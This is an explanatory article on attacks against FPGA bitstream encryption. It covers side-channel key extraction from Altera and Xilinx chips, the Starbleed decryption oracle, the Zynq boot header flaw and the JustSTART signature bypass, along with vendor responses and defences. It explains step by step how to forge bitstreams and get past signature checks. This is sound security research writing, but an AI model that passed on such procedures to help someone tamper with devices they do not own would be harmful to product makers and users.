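The software also showed that Altera used AES in counter mode. In this mode, the chip encrypts a counter that increases with each block and XORs the output with the data. Successive counter values differ in only a few bits, so much of the cipher's input stays the same between blocks. An attacker learns little about key bytes whose inputs never change. Moradi and Schneider later noted that the researchers needed a more elaborate measuring procedure than for the Xilinx chips.

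*Security Analysis of the Bitstream Encryption Scheme of Altera FPGAs* (Moradi, Oswald and colleagues, 2013) describes a practical attack on the Stratix II, which has a 128-bit key, using 30,000 measurements. The group then extended the attack to the Stratix III, which has a 256-bit key, in *Physical security evaluation of the bitstream encryption mechanism*.

### Chosen blocks and radiation

The early attacks on Xilinx chips used boards built for power measurement. A commercial product might need awkward modifications before its power use could be measured. The AES attack also needed billions of guesses. Moradi and Schneider removed both drawbacks in 2016 and showed that the newer 7-series was vulnerable too.

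They reduced the guessing by sending the decryptor blocks of their own choosing instead of a genuine bitstream. In each set of measurements they varied four of a block's 16 bytes and kept the other 12 constant. They chose the four so that each of AES's mixing groups contained one varying byte and three constant ones. For one byte of the register, the pattern of flips is then

Δ = 14 · S⁻¹(c ⊕ k) ⊕ c ⊕ δ

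Here c is the varying byte of the block, k is the matching byte of the round key, S⁻¹ is AES's decryption table, and the multiplication follows AES's arithmetic. The last term, δ, combines the contributions of the constant bytes and the rest of the key. The attacker doesn't know δ, but it is the same for every block in the set.

An attacker who predicts each bit separately does not need to know the constant δ. The prediction is right if the corresponding bit of δ is 0 and always inverted if it is 1, and inversion changes the sign of the correlation but not its size. The attacker therefore has to guess only k, which leaves 256 possibilities instead of 4.3 billion.

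The disadvantage is a weaker signal, because a single bit accounts for very little of the power that a 128-bit register uses. Each guess of k predicts 32 bits, and no single bit was enough to identify the right key byte. Moradi and Schneider combined all 32 and got the best results from a linear regression that estimated how much each bit contributed to the measurements.

When they attacked the second round key, the bit flips they expected between the second and third rounds gave only a weak correlation. By chance, they found a much stronger one when they compared the register's contents at the third round with those at the first. They could think of no circuit design that explained it, but the comparison worked on every chip they tested and made the second round key as easy to recover as the first.

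Sending arbitrary blocks can damage an FPGA because the chip decrypts them into random configuration data, which can create short circuits in the fabric. Moradi and Schneider avoided this by restarting the configuration after each measurement.

To avoid modifying the board, they measured radiation instead of power. Changing currents create changing magnetic fields, which a small probe held over the chip can pick up. They had to remove a heat-spreading metal lid from the Virtex-5 but left the other chips' packages intact. Recovering a full key requires eight sets of measurements, four for each of the two round keys.

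| Chip | Smallest feature size | Traces per set | Traces for the full key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtex-5 | 65 nm | 40,000 | 320,000 |
| Spartan-6 | 45 nm | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| Kintex-7 | 28 nm | 120,000 | 960,000 |
| Artix-7 | 28 nm | 200,000 | 1,600,000 |

The Artix-7 was the hardest to attack, partly because other components on its board added noise. Moradi and Schneider could still collect its 1.6 million traces in about a day and analyse them in a day and a half on one eight-core computer. The Spartan-6 took less than an hour in total. On the Virtex-5, their method used about five times as many traces as the 2012 attack but no graphics processors. The length of the bitstream no longer limited the number of traces, because an attacker who chooses the blocks can make as many as they like.

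The 7-series authenticates bitstreams with HMAC, but this did not hinder the attack because the engine decrypts a bitstream before checking its tag. By then the attacker has the measurement, and the recovered AES key also gives them the HMAC key. An engine that checked each bitstream before decrypting it would have rejected the attacker's chosen blocks.

Moradi and Schneider concluded that all Xilinx families from the Virtex-4 generation to the 7-series were vulnerable, since they share the same decryption circuit. Ender and colleagues wrote in 2020 that side-channel attacks require sophisticated equipment and expertise. Working out the circuits for the first time certainly required both. Repeating a published attack on a Spartan-6 is much easier, though it still requires physical access to the board and some skill with an oscilloscope.

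### Signature checks and key rolling

Xilinx responded by adding defences against side-channel attacks to its next generation of chips. Hettwer and colleagues describe two of these defences in the Zynq UltraScale+, which combines processors and FPGA fabric on a single chip.

The first is the RSA check before decryption, which limits an attacker to measuring the decryption of genuine files. This rules out the method that Moradi and Schneider used on the 7-series. It does not prevent the attacker from restarting the device and recording the same decryption repeatedly to average out the noise.

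The other defence, key rolling, limits how much data the chip decrypts under one key. The design software divides the bitstream into chunks and encrypts each with a different key. The chip stores only the key for the first chunk, and each chunk contains the key for the next.

To tell the right key guess from the wrong ones, an attacker needs to see the same key applied to many different inputs. The Virtex-II Pro applied its keys to about 70,000 different blocks at each power-up, and 25,000 were enough to reveal them. With key rolling, which gives each chunk of the bitstream its own key, the developer can reduce the number of blocks per key to a few dozen. Averaging repeated measurements of the same blocks does not get around this limit. The limit has to hold for every chunk, because an attacker who recovers one chunk's key can decrypt that chunk and all the later ones.

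Shorter chunks mean more keys to store and a longer file. Hettwer and colleagues calculated the overhead for a chip whose unencrypted bitstream is about 26.5 megabytes. With 100 or more blocks per key, encryption adds no more than 4 percent to the file's size. With eight blocks per key the file doubles in size, and with five the chip takes more than five times as long to start. Xilinx let developers choose the number of blocks per key but did not tell them which values were safe.

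### How many blocks per key are safe

Hettwer and colleagues, at Bosch and Ruhr University Bochum, attacked the chip to find a safe value. They removed the metal cap from a Zynq UltraScale+ and first held a probe over the silicon, but the signal was poor. They got a much better signal above a small package capacitor that smooths the AES circuit's power supply. They recorded each decryption 250 times and averaged the recordings.

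The chip uses AES-GCM, which encrypts data in counter mode. Of the 16 bytes that enter the cipher, 12 are a fixed starting value and four are the counter. During 256 successive encryptions, only the last byte of the counter changes. An attack on the first round can therefore recover only the key byte that the chip combines with that changing byte.

To get further, the researchers had to follow the effects of the changing byte through the cipher. In the second round, everything they did not know could be reduced to four one-byte constants, which they could guess separately. The third round had 16 such constants in groups of four, so each group again required 4.3 billion guesses. These constants would let them attack the round keys of the fourth and fifth rounds and calculate the full 256-bit key. But the constants change whenever the next byte of the counter does, which left at most 256 encryptions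 for finding them. Only 190 of those were usable, because the circuit works on four blocks at once.

The signal weakened with each round. The correlation fell from 0.153 in the first round to 0.078 in the third. By the 28/ρ² rule, a correlation of 0.078 requires about 4,600 encryptions, far more than the 190 available. Standard statistical methods recovered the key byte in the first round but failed in all later rounds.

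The researchers then trained neural networks on 200,000 averaged traces, recorded with random keys, to reduce each trace to a single number that correlated as strongly as possible with the bit flips. The best networks found the first-round key byte with fewer than 50 encryptions, compared with 130 for the best standard method, and several nearly always identified the second-round constants with 190. In the third round, the networks raised the correlation to about 0.165. By the rule, that correlation still requires about 1,000 encryptions, and the attack failed.

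Hettwer and colleagues could obtain information about eight of the key's 32 bytes. For seven of those, an attacker would also need four different bitstreams encrypted under the same key. The other 24 bytes remained unknown, far too many to find by trying every possibility.

They recommended changing the key after every 20 to 30 blocks, about half the number they needed to learn anything about the key. Changing the key this often makes the file 20 to 30 percent larger and start-up 15 to 25 percent slower. A limit of about 200 blocks would have stopped their own attack from recovering the full key, but they expected later work to extract a full key from 256 encryptions and wanted a margin.

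Their experiment favoured the attacker in some respects. They trained the networks on the same chip that they attacked, and the chip gave them a signal marking the start of each measurement. A real attacker would have to train on a different chip with its security features switched off, and small differences between the two could make the predictions less accurate. However, the AES circuit in the Zynq UltraScale+ has no masking, so its resistance depends on the developer's settings. If a developer uses encryption without the RSA check, an attacker can supply their own starting values, which makes a straightforward correlation attack possible again.

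## Starbleed, the 2020 flaw that broke the Xilinx 7-series

To extract a 7-series key by side channel, Moradi and Schneider had to hold a probe over the chip and record its electromagnetic radiation about a million times. *The Unpatchable Silicon*, published by Ender and colleagues in April 2020, describes how to read an encrypted 7-series bitstream through the chip's ordinary programming port, without such measurements. The attacker makes the chip decrypt the bitstream and reads out the result 32 bits at a time, without ever learning the AES key.

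An attacker can use the FPGA itself to decrypt the design, which makes it what cryptographers call a decryption oracle. The researchers named the flaw Starbleed after WBSTAR, the register through which the decrypted design leaks.

### A register that survives the reset

The 7-series engine carries out the commands in an encrypted bitstream before it checks the HMAC tag. A failed check therefore stops the design from starting, but the commands have already run.

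One of the registers that these commands can write to holds the address from which the chip loads its next bitstream after a reset. This register supports MultiBoot, a Xilinx feature that lets a product keep several bitstreams in flash memory and switch between them, for example to fall back on a working design after a bad update. Because the chip needs the address after the reset, the register has to keep its contents while the reset clears the fabric and most other registers.

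Anyone connected to JTAG or SelectMAP can read this register, because the device blocks readback only for the fabric. The register holds an address, which reveals nothing about the design, so there was no obvious reason to hide it.

The attacker alters one command in the encrypted bitstream so that the engine writes decrypted design data into the address register. When the attacker loads the altered file, the tag no longer matches, so the engine rejects the bitstream and resets the chip, as it should. The attacker then sends a short unencrypted bitstream to read the register, which holds 32 bits of the decrypted design. After another reset, the attacker repeats the process for the next 32 bits.

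### Altering a command without the key

The attacker knows what the encrypted command is without decrypting it, because Vivado, Xilinx's design software, puts the same commands at the start of every encrypted bitstream. Only the settings that follow each command vary. The attacker needs to know just one 32-bit word for the attack to work.

The attacker can then change that word because cipher block chaining (CBC) is malleable. Each decrypted block is Pᵢ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁, so editing the previous encrypted block, Cᵢ₋₁, changes Pᵢ.

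Suppose again that blocks are four bits long. The command 0100 loads the data that follows into the fabric, and 0111 loads it into the address register. The file contains C₁ = 1010 and C₂ = 0011, and D(C₂) is 1110, which the attacker doesn't know. The chip recovers P₂ = 1110 ⊕ 1010 = 0100, so the data goes to the fabric.

The attacker wants 0111 instead. It differs from 0100 in the last two bits, so they flip the last two bits of C₁, which becomes 1001. The chip now recovers 1110 ⊕ 1001 = 0111, and the data goes to the register. The same trick works for any pattern of flips Δ:

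D(Cᵢ) ⊕ (Cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ Δ) = Pᵢ ⊕ Δ

The real commands are 32 bits long and the blocks 128, but the arithmetic is the same.

The edited block, C₁, still decrypts to random bits, but in Starbleed that block contains only material for computing the HMAC tag, which will be wrong anyway.

Shuffling the opening commands would not have helped much. Ender and colleagues point out that only a limited number of commands are valid, so an attacker could try the possibilities until one worked. The attacker would have to guess only one command correctly.

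### From decryption to forgery

Decrypting the bitstream breaks confidentiality. It is less obvious why a decryption oracle should also break authenticity, since making a valid bitstream seems to require encryption, and the chip only decrypts. The answer comes from rearranging the CBC formula:

Cᵢ₋₁ = D(Cᵢ) ⊕ Pᵢ

Computing the right-hand side requires no encryption. An attacker who picks a block Cᵢ and learns D(Cᵢ) can calculate the previous block that will make the chip recover any chosen Pᵢ. To get D(Cᵢ), the attacker has the oracle decrypt Cᵢ, then XORs the result with the known block that preceded it.

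The attacker therefore builds the file backwards. Suppose they want the chip to recover the two blocks 0101 and 1100, in that order. They choose any value for the last encrypted block, such as C₂ = 0011, and learn from the oracle that D(C₂) is 1110. The block before it must then be C₁ = 1110 ⊕ 1100 = 0010. They submit C₁ to the oracle and learn that D(C₁) is 1001. Since C₁ is the first block, the value before it is the initialization vector, which must be 1001 ⊕ 0101 = 1100. The attacker can set this vector freely because it is in the unencrypted header.

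When the chip decrypts the forged file, it gets 1001 ⊕ 1100 = 0101 and then 1110 ⊕ 0010 = 1100, as the attacker intended. Ender and colleagues took the method from earlier work by the security researchers Rizzo and Duong.

The forged file still needs a valid HMAC tag, but the HMAC key is carried inside the encrypted bitstream, and the chip uses whichever key it finds there. An attacker who can encrypt arbitrary data can therefore choose their own HMAC key, compute the matching tag and encrypt both. The check then confirms only that the tag was computed with the key in the file.

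If the chip had stored the HMAC key separately, as Drimer proposed in 2007, Starbleed would still have exposed the design, but the attacker could not have forged a bitstream without obtaining that key some other way.

### How long it takes

A Kintex-7 bitstream of 53,540,576 bits contains 1,673,143 32-bit words, and the attacker has to read all of them. Ender and colleagues needed 7.9 milliseconds per word, which makes about 13,200 seconds, or 3 hours and 40 minutes. They report 3 hours and 42 minutes, and rounding in the 7.9 figure could explain the difference.

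Communication with the chip takes up much of this time. To get each 32-bit word out, the attacker must send more than 200 words and reset the chip twice. The researchers used an off-the-shelf microcontroller board that generated the JTAG signals in software, and they thought a better implementation could be faster.

The time grows in proportion to the length of the bitstream, so they could estimate it for other chips from the Kintex-7 result.

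| Chip | Bitstream length (bits) | Time to decrypt |
|---|---|---|
| Artix-7 XC7A12T | 9,934,432 | 41 min |
| Artix-7 XC7A35T | 17,536,096 | 1 h 12 min |
| Spartan-7 XC7S100 | 29,494,496 | 2 h 1 min |
| Kintex-7 XC7K160T | 53,540,576 | 3 h 42 min |
| Kintex-7 XC7K480T | 149,880,032 | 10 h 17 min |
| Virtex-7 XC7VX1140T | 385,127,680 | 26 h 25 min |

The researchers also list 18 minutes for the XC7S6, the smallest Spartan-7. That figure is only nominal because, according to a Xilinx data sheet quoted in Elinoff's *Bitstream Breach* (2020), the XC7S6 and XC7S15 have no bitstream encryption to break.

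Forging a complete bitstream takes as long as decrypting one, since each forged block requires one decryption. Making a small change to an existing design can be much faster. No design uses the whole FPGA, so its bitstream has blocks that affect nothing. The attacker re-encrypts backwards from the change until they reach one of these blocks. The unused block decrypts to random bits, which the design ignores, and everything before it can stay as it was.

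#### One key for a whole product line

Sharing one key across devices makes keys far easier to manage but also speeds up the attack. An attacker with two such devices can decrypt half of the bitstream on each, halving the time, and ten devices could decrypt a Kintex-7 bitstream in about 22 minutes.

More seriously, if units share a key, an attacker can buy one, spend a night forging a bitstream on it, and then load the result into somebody else's unit in the time an ordinary update takes. If each chip had its own key, the attacker would have to use the victim's own FPGA as the oracle.

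#### Virtex-6

The Virtex-6, the generation before the 7-series, has nearly the same configuration engine and the same flaw. But two bits of its address register do not exist in the silicon and always read as zero, so the attacker recovers only 30 of every 32 bits.

A design with 6 percent of its bits missing is still useful to someone who wants to understand it. Ender and colleagues expected that an attacker could repair much of the wiring, because only some connections make sense. The look-up tables are harder to repair, since any combination of bits is a possible logic function. The gaps should also make forgery more difficult, because the forger's calculation requires the whole decrypted block.

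### What the attacker needs

The attacker needs the encrypted bitstream, access to JTAG or SelectMAP, and a chip that already holds the right key. Any product in use contains such a chip.

An attacker who has the device can copy the bitstream from the board. Otherwise, they may find it in the firmware of the microcontroller that configures the FPGA, or download it from the manufacturer's website as part of an update.

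Port access depends on how the manufacturer stores the key. A battery-backed key has to be loaded through JTAG, so the finished board will have a JTAG connection. A manufacturer using eFuses can burn in the key on a different board and leave JTAG out of the product, though the product may then load its bitstream through SelectMAP.

An intruder can carry out the attack remotely by taking over a microcontroller or processor that connects to both a network and one of these two ports. Products that load their FPGA directly from a flash chip, with nothing else connected to the port, can't be attacked remotely this way.

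Ender and colleagues tested a Kintex-7, an Artix-7 and a Virtex-6 on development boards. Because Xilinx's documentation describes the same encryption engine for every 7-series chip that has encryption, they concluded that all of those chips are vulnerable. In the Kintex-7 experiment, a second chip on the same board carried out the attack through SelectMAP, on instructions from a computer. A compromised processor in a real product would be in much the same position. They did not demonstrate breaking into a product's processor over a network, but intruders regularly do that kind of thing by other means.

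A remote attack would be conspicuous, though, because the FPGA resets twice for every word and can't do its normal job during the attack. Decrypting the Kintex-7 bitstream on a live system would make the FPGA unavailable for nearly four hours. If units share a key, the intruder can avoid this problem too by decrypting the bitstream on a unit of their own.

### Disclosure and the dispute over severity

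The researchers reported the flaw to Xilinx on 24 September 2019. Xilinx confirmed it the next day and agreed that no patch was possible without changing the silicon. At the time, the 7-series brought in around 35 percent of the company's revenue.

The paper went online on 15 April 2020, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Critical “Starbleed” vulnerability in FPGA chips identified* (2020), and Xilinx issued an advisory to its customers. That August, the USENIX Security Symposium gave Ender and colleagues a Distinguished Paper Award.

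In the part of its advisory that Tech Monitor quotes, Xilinx accepted that the researchers had defeated the chips' security. It gave the same causes as the researchers: an edit to one CBC block does not garble everything after it, and commands can run before authentication has passed. But Xilinx argued that the attack was about as complex as the known power-analysis attacks on these chips, and so did not "weaken their security posture".

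Xilinx also gave the press a statement, which Clarke prints in full in *‘Starbleed’ vulnerability revealed in Xilinx FPGAs*. In it, the company said that the only proven way to carry out the attack is with close physical access to the chip, and that an adversary with such access poses many other threats. Xilinx advised customers to build in tamper protection that keeps people away from the chip.

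The comparison with power analysis has some merit. Moradi and Schneider had already extracted keys from the 7-series in 2016, in two or three days at most. Their attack is worse for the victim in one respect, because it yields the key itself. The attacker can then decrypt every later bitstream on a computer, whereas a Starbleed attacker needs access to a chip again for each new version the manufacturer releases.

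This is a strange defence, since it amounts to saying that the encryption was already broken. It also understates how much more skill side-channel attacks require. They need an oscilloscope and someone who can get a clean signal from a noisy board. Starbleed requires digital messages sent through a standard port, and once somebody has written the software, other people can run it. A processor on the same board can also send those messages, but it would not normally be able to record the chip's radiation for a side-channel attack.

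Some of the trade press sided with Xilinx. Electronic Design's *Starbleed FPGA Hacks Aren’t as Bad as You Think* (2020) calls the paper good and its attacks valid, but considers the flaw relatively minor compared with others a system may have. Many products do not need bitstream encryption. Devices without a network connection are safe from remote attack, and data centres, where a standard board would be an attractive target, were using newer chips without the flaw. The article also argues that changing an FPGA design is much harder than changing software, because each design depends on what the manufacturer has connected to the chip.

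This last argument is strongest when an attacker wants to make a subtle change to an unfamiliar product. It does not apply to copying the design, which requires no understanding of it, or to replacing it outright. The article's suggestion of flash-based FPGAs as an alternative also looks optimistic given the ProASIC3, whose maker had promised that nobody could read its configuration.

Tech Monitor thought attackers were unlikely to use Starbleed in practice, since they could get into a data centre more easily through unpatched network equipment or phishing. It also noted that researchers tend to play up the flaws they find, while vendors tend to play them down.

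The researchers had made their case before most of this criticism appeared. In the paper, they wrote that anyone with access to the encrypted bitstream and a configuration port, "even remotely", could mount the attack without measuring equipment or expertise in electronics. In the university's announcement, Paar conceded that a remote attack would take detailed knowledge but maintained that it was possible without physical access to the FPGA. Ender, Moradi and Paar still called the attack a full break of the encryption in *Starbleed* (2020), the slides for their August talk.

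Both sides were describing real situations. Starbleed added little risk for a manufacturer whose devices sit in locked rooms and whose FPGAs load from a private flash chip, but a good deal more for one whose FPGA is configured by a networked processor. Xilinx's main reassurance was that an attacker needs physical access, which an attacker who owns the device already has. Hackaday's *Researchers Break FPGA Encryption Using FPGA Encryption* (2020), written partly from the owner's side, told its readers, many of them hobbyists, that they could now run their own designs on hardware with a locked 7-series chip, although the hours of encryption would make debugging "horribly awkward".

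### Workarounds for boards with vulnerable chips

For developers who have to keep using these chips, Ender and colleagues proposed two measures to make the attack harder, though neither repairs the flaw.

The first is a circuit on the board that erases the key during an attack. Two bits of the address register also control two of the chip's pins, which MultiBoot products can use to select a section of flash memory, and a third bit switches those pins on. During the attack, the register fills with pieces of the decrypted design, so some of the leaked bits appear on the pins. A developer can wire one of these pins to this circuit, which then cuts both the FPGA's main power and the battery that preserves the key. Losing main power wipes the register before the attacker can read it, and losing the battery erases the key, which ends the attack.

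If design data were random, one word in eight would have all three bits set, and an attacker would trigger the trap almost immediately. Real design data is far from random, so the researchers suggest planting, throughout the unused parts of the bitstream, words that trigger it.

The trap could work well against a remote intruder, who has no way to rewire the board. An attacker with physical access can look for the connection and cut it. The trap also depends on a battery-backed key. If the key is in eFuses, it can't be erased, so the attacker loses the words that trigger a reset but can still collect the others. The trap monitors only this one register, so it would miss an attack through any other readable register that survives a reset. More fundamentally, the researchers acknowledge that the trap relies on the board, while bitstream encryption is supposed to work even if the FPGA is the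 only trustworthy part on it.

The second measure is obfuscation, which makes the design harder to use or understand once someone has decrypted it. A developer can tie the design to a particular chip with a physical unclonable function, so that a copy won't unlock on another FPGA. This function is a circuit that turns tiny manufacturing differences into a value unique to that chip. The developer can also add dummy states to the control logic to confuse anyone trying to work out what it does. An earlier benchmark of such techniques treated 5 percent extra chip area as realistic and 10 percent as acceptable for sensitive designs. Ender and colleagues cite other work, some of it by Paar, that found weaknesses in the existing methods.

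Obfuscation addresses only copying and reverse engineering. It does not stop an attacker from replacing the original design with another, so it does not help a developer worried about authenticity.

Electronic Design proposed having the microcontroller that handles updates in many products run its own checks before passing a bitstream to the FPGA. This would stop forged updates sent through the normal channel, but not an intruder who already controls the microcontroller or an owner who connects directly to the port.

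### Validate before use

Ender and colleagues recommend that new chips "validate before use", meaning that a chip should not act on data until it has confirmed that the data is authentic. Under this rule, the 7-series engine would have rejected the altered command without carrying it out. Xilinx could also have closed this particular leak by clearing the address register after a failed check or making it unreadable. But the engine would still have carried out unauthenticated commands, and attackers could have looked for another one to abuse.

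The rule is hard to follow on an FPGA that cannot store a whole bitstream while it checks the tag, a limit Drimer had to work around in 2007. One solution is to divide the bitstream into small blocks and check each as it arrives. Xilinx seems to have done this in the UltraScale families, on which the researchers could not get Starbleed to work. They noticed that 32 bits in each 256-bit block had no visible function and guessed they were a checksum. Ender and colleagues confirm in *JustSTART* that the engine has a proprietary checksum for every eight words, part of a protection scheme that *A Cautionary Note on Protecting Xilinx' UltraScale(+) Bitstream Encryption and Authentication Engine* (2022) examines. Another option is to move decryption into the fabric, where a developer can patch it.

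Xilinx might have caught the flaw before selling any chips. Its public documentation described both the encryption scheme and the behaviour of the address register, and the researchers found the attack by studying that documentation alongside their experiments. Ordinary verification would have missed the flaw because it checks that a chip matches its specification, and the flaw was in the specification.

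To find the flaw, engineers would have had to state a security rule, such as "decrypted data must never reach a readable register", and test the specification against it. Software exists for such tests, and some of it labels secret data and traces where that data can flow through a circuit. Mathematical proofs require engineers to label every signal correctly, which is slow and error-prone, and tools that analyse individual logic gates scale poorly to large chips.

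For *JustSTART*, Ender and colleagues built a cruder tool, ConFuzz, which generates large numbers of slightly altered bitstreams, loads them into a real FPGA, and flags unexpected values in the engine's registers. It needs no access to the chip's internal design. On the 7-series, it rediscovered Starbleed automatically, but the researchers already knew about the flaw when they designed their tests, so this is weaker evidence that the method works than a blind discovery would have been. On the newer UltraScale chips, it also found a previously unreported flaw in the RSA signature check.

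## Signature checks bypassed in newer Xilinx chips, 2019 to 2024

Ender and colleagues could not get Starbleed to work on UltraScale and UltraScale+ chips, whose configuration engine has stronger checks than the 7-series engine. But between 2019 and 2024, researchers found ways around the checks on these chips and on Xilinx's Zynq chips, which combine processors with FPGA fabric. Some flaws are in the silicon, and others are in software that developers can replace. A few appear only when a developer chooses unsafe settings.

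### Why UltraScale seemed immune

On its own, the AES-GCM encryption in UltraScale chips is even easier to tamper with than the CBC of the 7-series. It works in counter mode, where decryption follows this formula:

Pᵢ = Cᵢ ⊕ E(Nᵢ)

Here Nᵢ is the counter value for block i, and E is AES encryption under the secret key. Suppose blocks are four bits long, E(N₁) is 1011 and C₁ is 1111, so P₁ is 0100. An attacker who flips the last two bits of C₁ makes the chip recover 1100 ⊕ 1011 = 0111. Nothing else changes in counter mode, whereas in CBC a change like this also turns the previous block into random bits.

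GCM's tag reveals the change, but a chip can verify the tag only after receiving all the data it covers. By then, an engine that acts on data as it arrives may already have carried out an altered command. Xilinx therefore added the running checksum, called X-GHASH, which covers eight 32-bit words at a time. If a Starbleed attacker alters a command, the next checksum fails, so the engine can stop before much of the design leaks.

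RSA signatures give stronger protection because the engine checks them before decryption. When RSA is enabled, the chip uses AES in counter mode without the GCM tag or the running checksum, so authenticity depends entirely on the signature.

One fuse makes the chip reject unencrypted bitstreams, and another makes it reject unsigned ones. The developer can burn either fuse, both or neither.

The evidence that UltraScale was immune to Starbleed was weaker than it appeared. Ender and colleagues wrote that details of the new bitstream format were not yet public. A Starbleed attacker has to know what the encrypted commands are, so the lack of documentation may have provided some of the protection.

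### Encrypt-only boot on the Zynq UltraScale+

The security company F-Secure found a way around AES-GCM on the Zynq UltraScale+ before Starbleed became public. *Hardware security team says flawed secure boot schemes becoming too common* (Pilkey, 2019) describes two flaws that the company's hardware team discovered in the chip.

An ordinary FPGA can fetch its own bitstream at power-up, but a Zynq starts a processor first. The processor runs the boot ROM, a small program that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon. The boot ROM reads a header from external memory and uses it to find and start the first-stage boot loader. The loader then loads the remaining software and the bitstream, using partition headers that list each piece and where it belongs. Anyone who controls the loader therefore has much control over what is loaded into the FPGA fabric.

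Xilinx offered two ways to protect this process. One, hardware root of trust, uses RSA signatures with 4,096-bit keys, according to AMD's *Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC Embedded Design Tutorial* (2025). The other, encrypt-only boot, uses no signatures but requires everything the chip loads to be encrypted and authenticated with AES-GCM, according to Xilinx's *Zynq Ultrascale+ MPSoC Security Features*.

That protection did not extend to the headers. According to All About Circuits' *Security Flaw Found in Xilinx Zinc UltraScale+ Encrypt Only Secure Boot*, the boot header contains the address where the processor starts running the loader. An attacker can change this address so that the processor starts somewhere else. An attacker can also hide instructions inside a partition header and make the header point to itself. In both cases, the chip runs the attacker's code without the attacker having to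 break AES or learn the key.

Xilinx could in theory have fixed the partition header flaw with a software update. But the boot header flaw is in the boot ROM, so an attacker could still use it on an updated chip. Only new silicon could remove it, according to F-Secure's advisory, as quoted by the news site Cyware. The flaw affected every Zynq UltraScale+ model.

F-Secure reported its findings to Xilinx in June 2019 and published them that August. Xilinx issued an advisory, updated its technical manual and recommended hardware root of trust, which does authenticate the headers. It advised customers who had to keep using encrypt-only boot to consider protections elsewhere in their systems.

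*CVE-2019-5478* (2019), the flaw's entry in MITRE's public vulnerability catalogue, classifies it as a violation of secure design principles. This seems right, because the cipher worked as intended on the data it covered, and the mistake was letting the chip act on data it did not cover.

### Starbleed returns under unsafe settings

In 2022 Ender, Moradi and Paar, now working with Leander, showed that Starbleed is possible on UltraScale chips by getting past the running checksum that had seemed to block it. *A Cautionary Note on Protecting Xilinx' UltraScale(+) Bitstream Encryption and Authentication Engine* presents four attacks. Two target the encryption and the checksum, and the other two are downgrade attacks, which get a system to accept weaker authentication than it should.

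All four attacks require settings that Xilinx does not recommend, so the researchers concluded that users should be largely secure. They still thought it quite likely that some developers had chosen unsafe settings. The chips have many options, and the security organisation OWASP includes misconfiguration in its widely used list of the ten most serious problems.

ConFuzz, the researchers' tool for testing configuration engines, later produced evidence of the same underlying weakness. It ran about 20 million altered bitstreams on an UltraScale+ board over roughly eight days, with encryption on and signatures not enforced, and pieces of decrypted data appeared in readable registers. The engine therefore still carries out altered commands before the next checksum catches them, though the checksum limits what an attacker can gain. Ender and colleagues also found three other registers that can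 leak data as Starbleed's address register does. On the Virtex-6, where the address register is missing two bits, one of these three might give the attacker complete words, but the team had no Virtex-6 board left to test.

A bad setting can undo even a sound cipher. Two bitstreams encrypted in counter mode, for example, must never share both a key and a starting counter. If they do, E(Nᵢ) is the same for both, and combining the encrypted files cancels it out:

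Cᵢ ⊕ C′ᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ P′ᵢ

An attacker who knows one design can then work out the other. In GCM, the same mistake can also expose the secret value used to compute tags, which lets the attacker forge them.

Unsafe settings can also come from the design software rather than the developer. In June 2024 AMD disclosed that its Vivado design software sometimes used insecure encryption settings for chips built from several pieces of silicon in one package. According to AMD's *Design Advisory for UltraScale 3D ICs and UltraScale+ 3D ICs* (2024), an attacker who has a bitstream encrypted with these settings can forge others that any chip with the same key will accept, and can sometimes decrypt all or part of the original.

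AMD's *Design Advisory for Versal ACAP, Zynq UltraScale+ MPSoC/RFSoC and UltraScale/UltraScale+ FPGA Devices* (2022) warns that an attacker might take over the signature feature if a customer does not use it. Someone who can program the fuses could store the hash of their own public key and then shut out the developer's designs, which AMD compares to ransomware.

### JustSTART: an unverified design in the fabric

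The JustSTART attack, published in 2024, lets an attacker load an unsigned design onto an UltraScale FPGA even if the developer has burned the signature fuse. It exploits the first published flaw in the RSA check on these chips. Burning the fuse had seemed to protect developers from the earlier Starbleed attack.

The flaw stems from a shortage of memory, the same problem Drimer faced in 2007. To check a signature before using the bitstream, the engine has to store the whole file, and a separate memory of that size would take up too much of the chip. Xilinx therefore loaded the design straight into the fabric and left it inactive until the check was complete. Only the commands that accompany the design have their own small buffer.

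Loading a signed bitstream then goes as follows:

1. The engine reads a short unsigned header.
2. It stores the design in the fabric and the signed commands in the buffer, without carrying out any of them.
3. An unsigned command at the end of the file tells it to check the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the engine decrypts the design where necessary and carries out the signed commands, which start it.

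The command that triggers the signature check has to run before the engine has verified anything, so it comes from the unsigned part of the file. An attacker can replace it with a command that starts the design. The design is already in the fabric, so it runs even though the engine hasn't checked the signature.

JustSTART is far quicker than Starbleed, which takes hours of repeated decryption. The attacker loads one altered file once and needs no secret key or measuring equipment, but must be able to change the memory that stores the bitstream or reach a configuration port. With that access, they can load their own design or modify one that the developer signed but did not encrypt.

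Xilinx could have prevented this by preventing the engine from starting any design until it had recorded a successful signature check. It could also have made the check begin automatically after the last signed word arrived, which the engine can detect because each part of a signed bitstream has a fixed length for a given chip. The UltraScale engine validates signed commands before using them, but an unsigned command can still start the design.

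The attack does not work with an encrypted design. The engine decrypts only after checking the signature, so skipping the check leaves scrambled data in the fabric. For the same reason, JustSTART does not reveal encrypted designs.

Ender and colleagues also tried to break confidentiality. They planned to use JustSTART to load a design that controlled ICAP, the internal port on which the chip places few restrictions. The design would have the engine decrypt someone else's bitstream and then read back the result. However, the engine would not switch on its decryptor after loading an unencrypted signed bitstream, and they found no way to make it decrypt a file that lacked a valid signature. The failure of several approaches is reasonable evidence that the encryption holds, but not proof.

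JustSTART also weakens one remedy proposed after Starbleed, which was to move decryption into the fabric so that developers could patch it. In that scheme, the chip first loads a signed but unencrypted bitstream containing a decryption circuit, which gets its key from a physical unclonable function. Anyone can read this bitstream, so the key is safe only if nobody can alter the bitstream. Ender and colleagues had acknowledged that the signature check would be the one part nobody could patch. On an UltraScale chip that does not enforce encryption, an attacker could use JustSTART to load an altered circuit that reveals the key.

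### How fuzzing found the flaw

Fuzzing means feeding a system many altered inputs and watching for unexpected behaviour. Software testers often use it and can usually see much of what the program is doing, but Ender and colleagues had to work with only the finished chips and incomplete documentation.

ConFuzz includes a description of the bitstream format and can recalculate checksums, encryption and signatures after changing a file. Purely random changes would have been useless, because the engine rejects most malformed files for uninteresting reasons. The researchers define in advance which results count as a "crash" worth investigating.

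The researchers wrote 71 fuzzers, each with its own target in the engine, and ran about 83 million test cases in roughly two weeks. The tests produced 1,677 crashes. They used one board at a time for UltraScale+ and a cluster of 15 boards for the 7-series.

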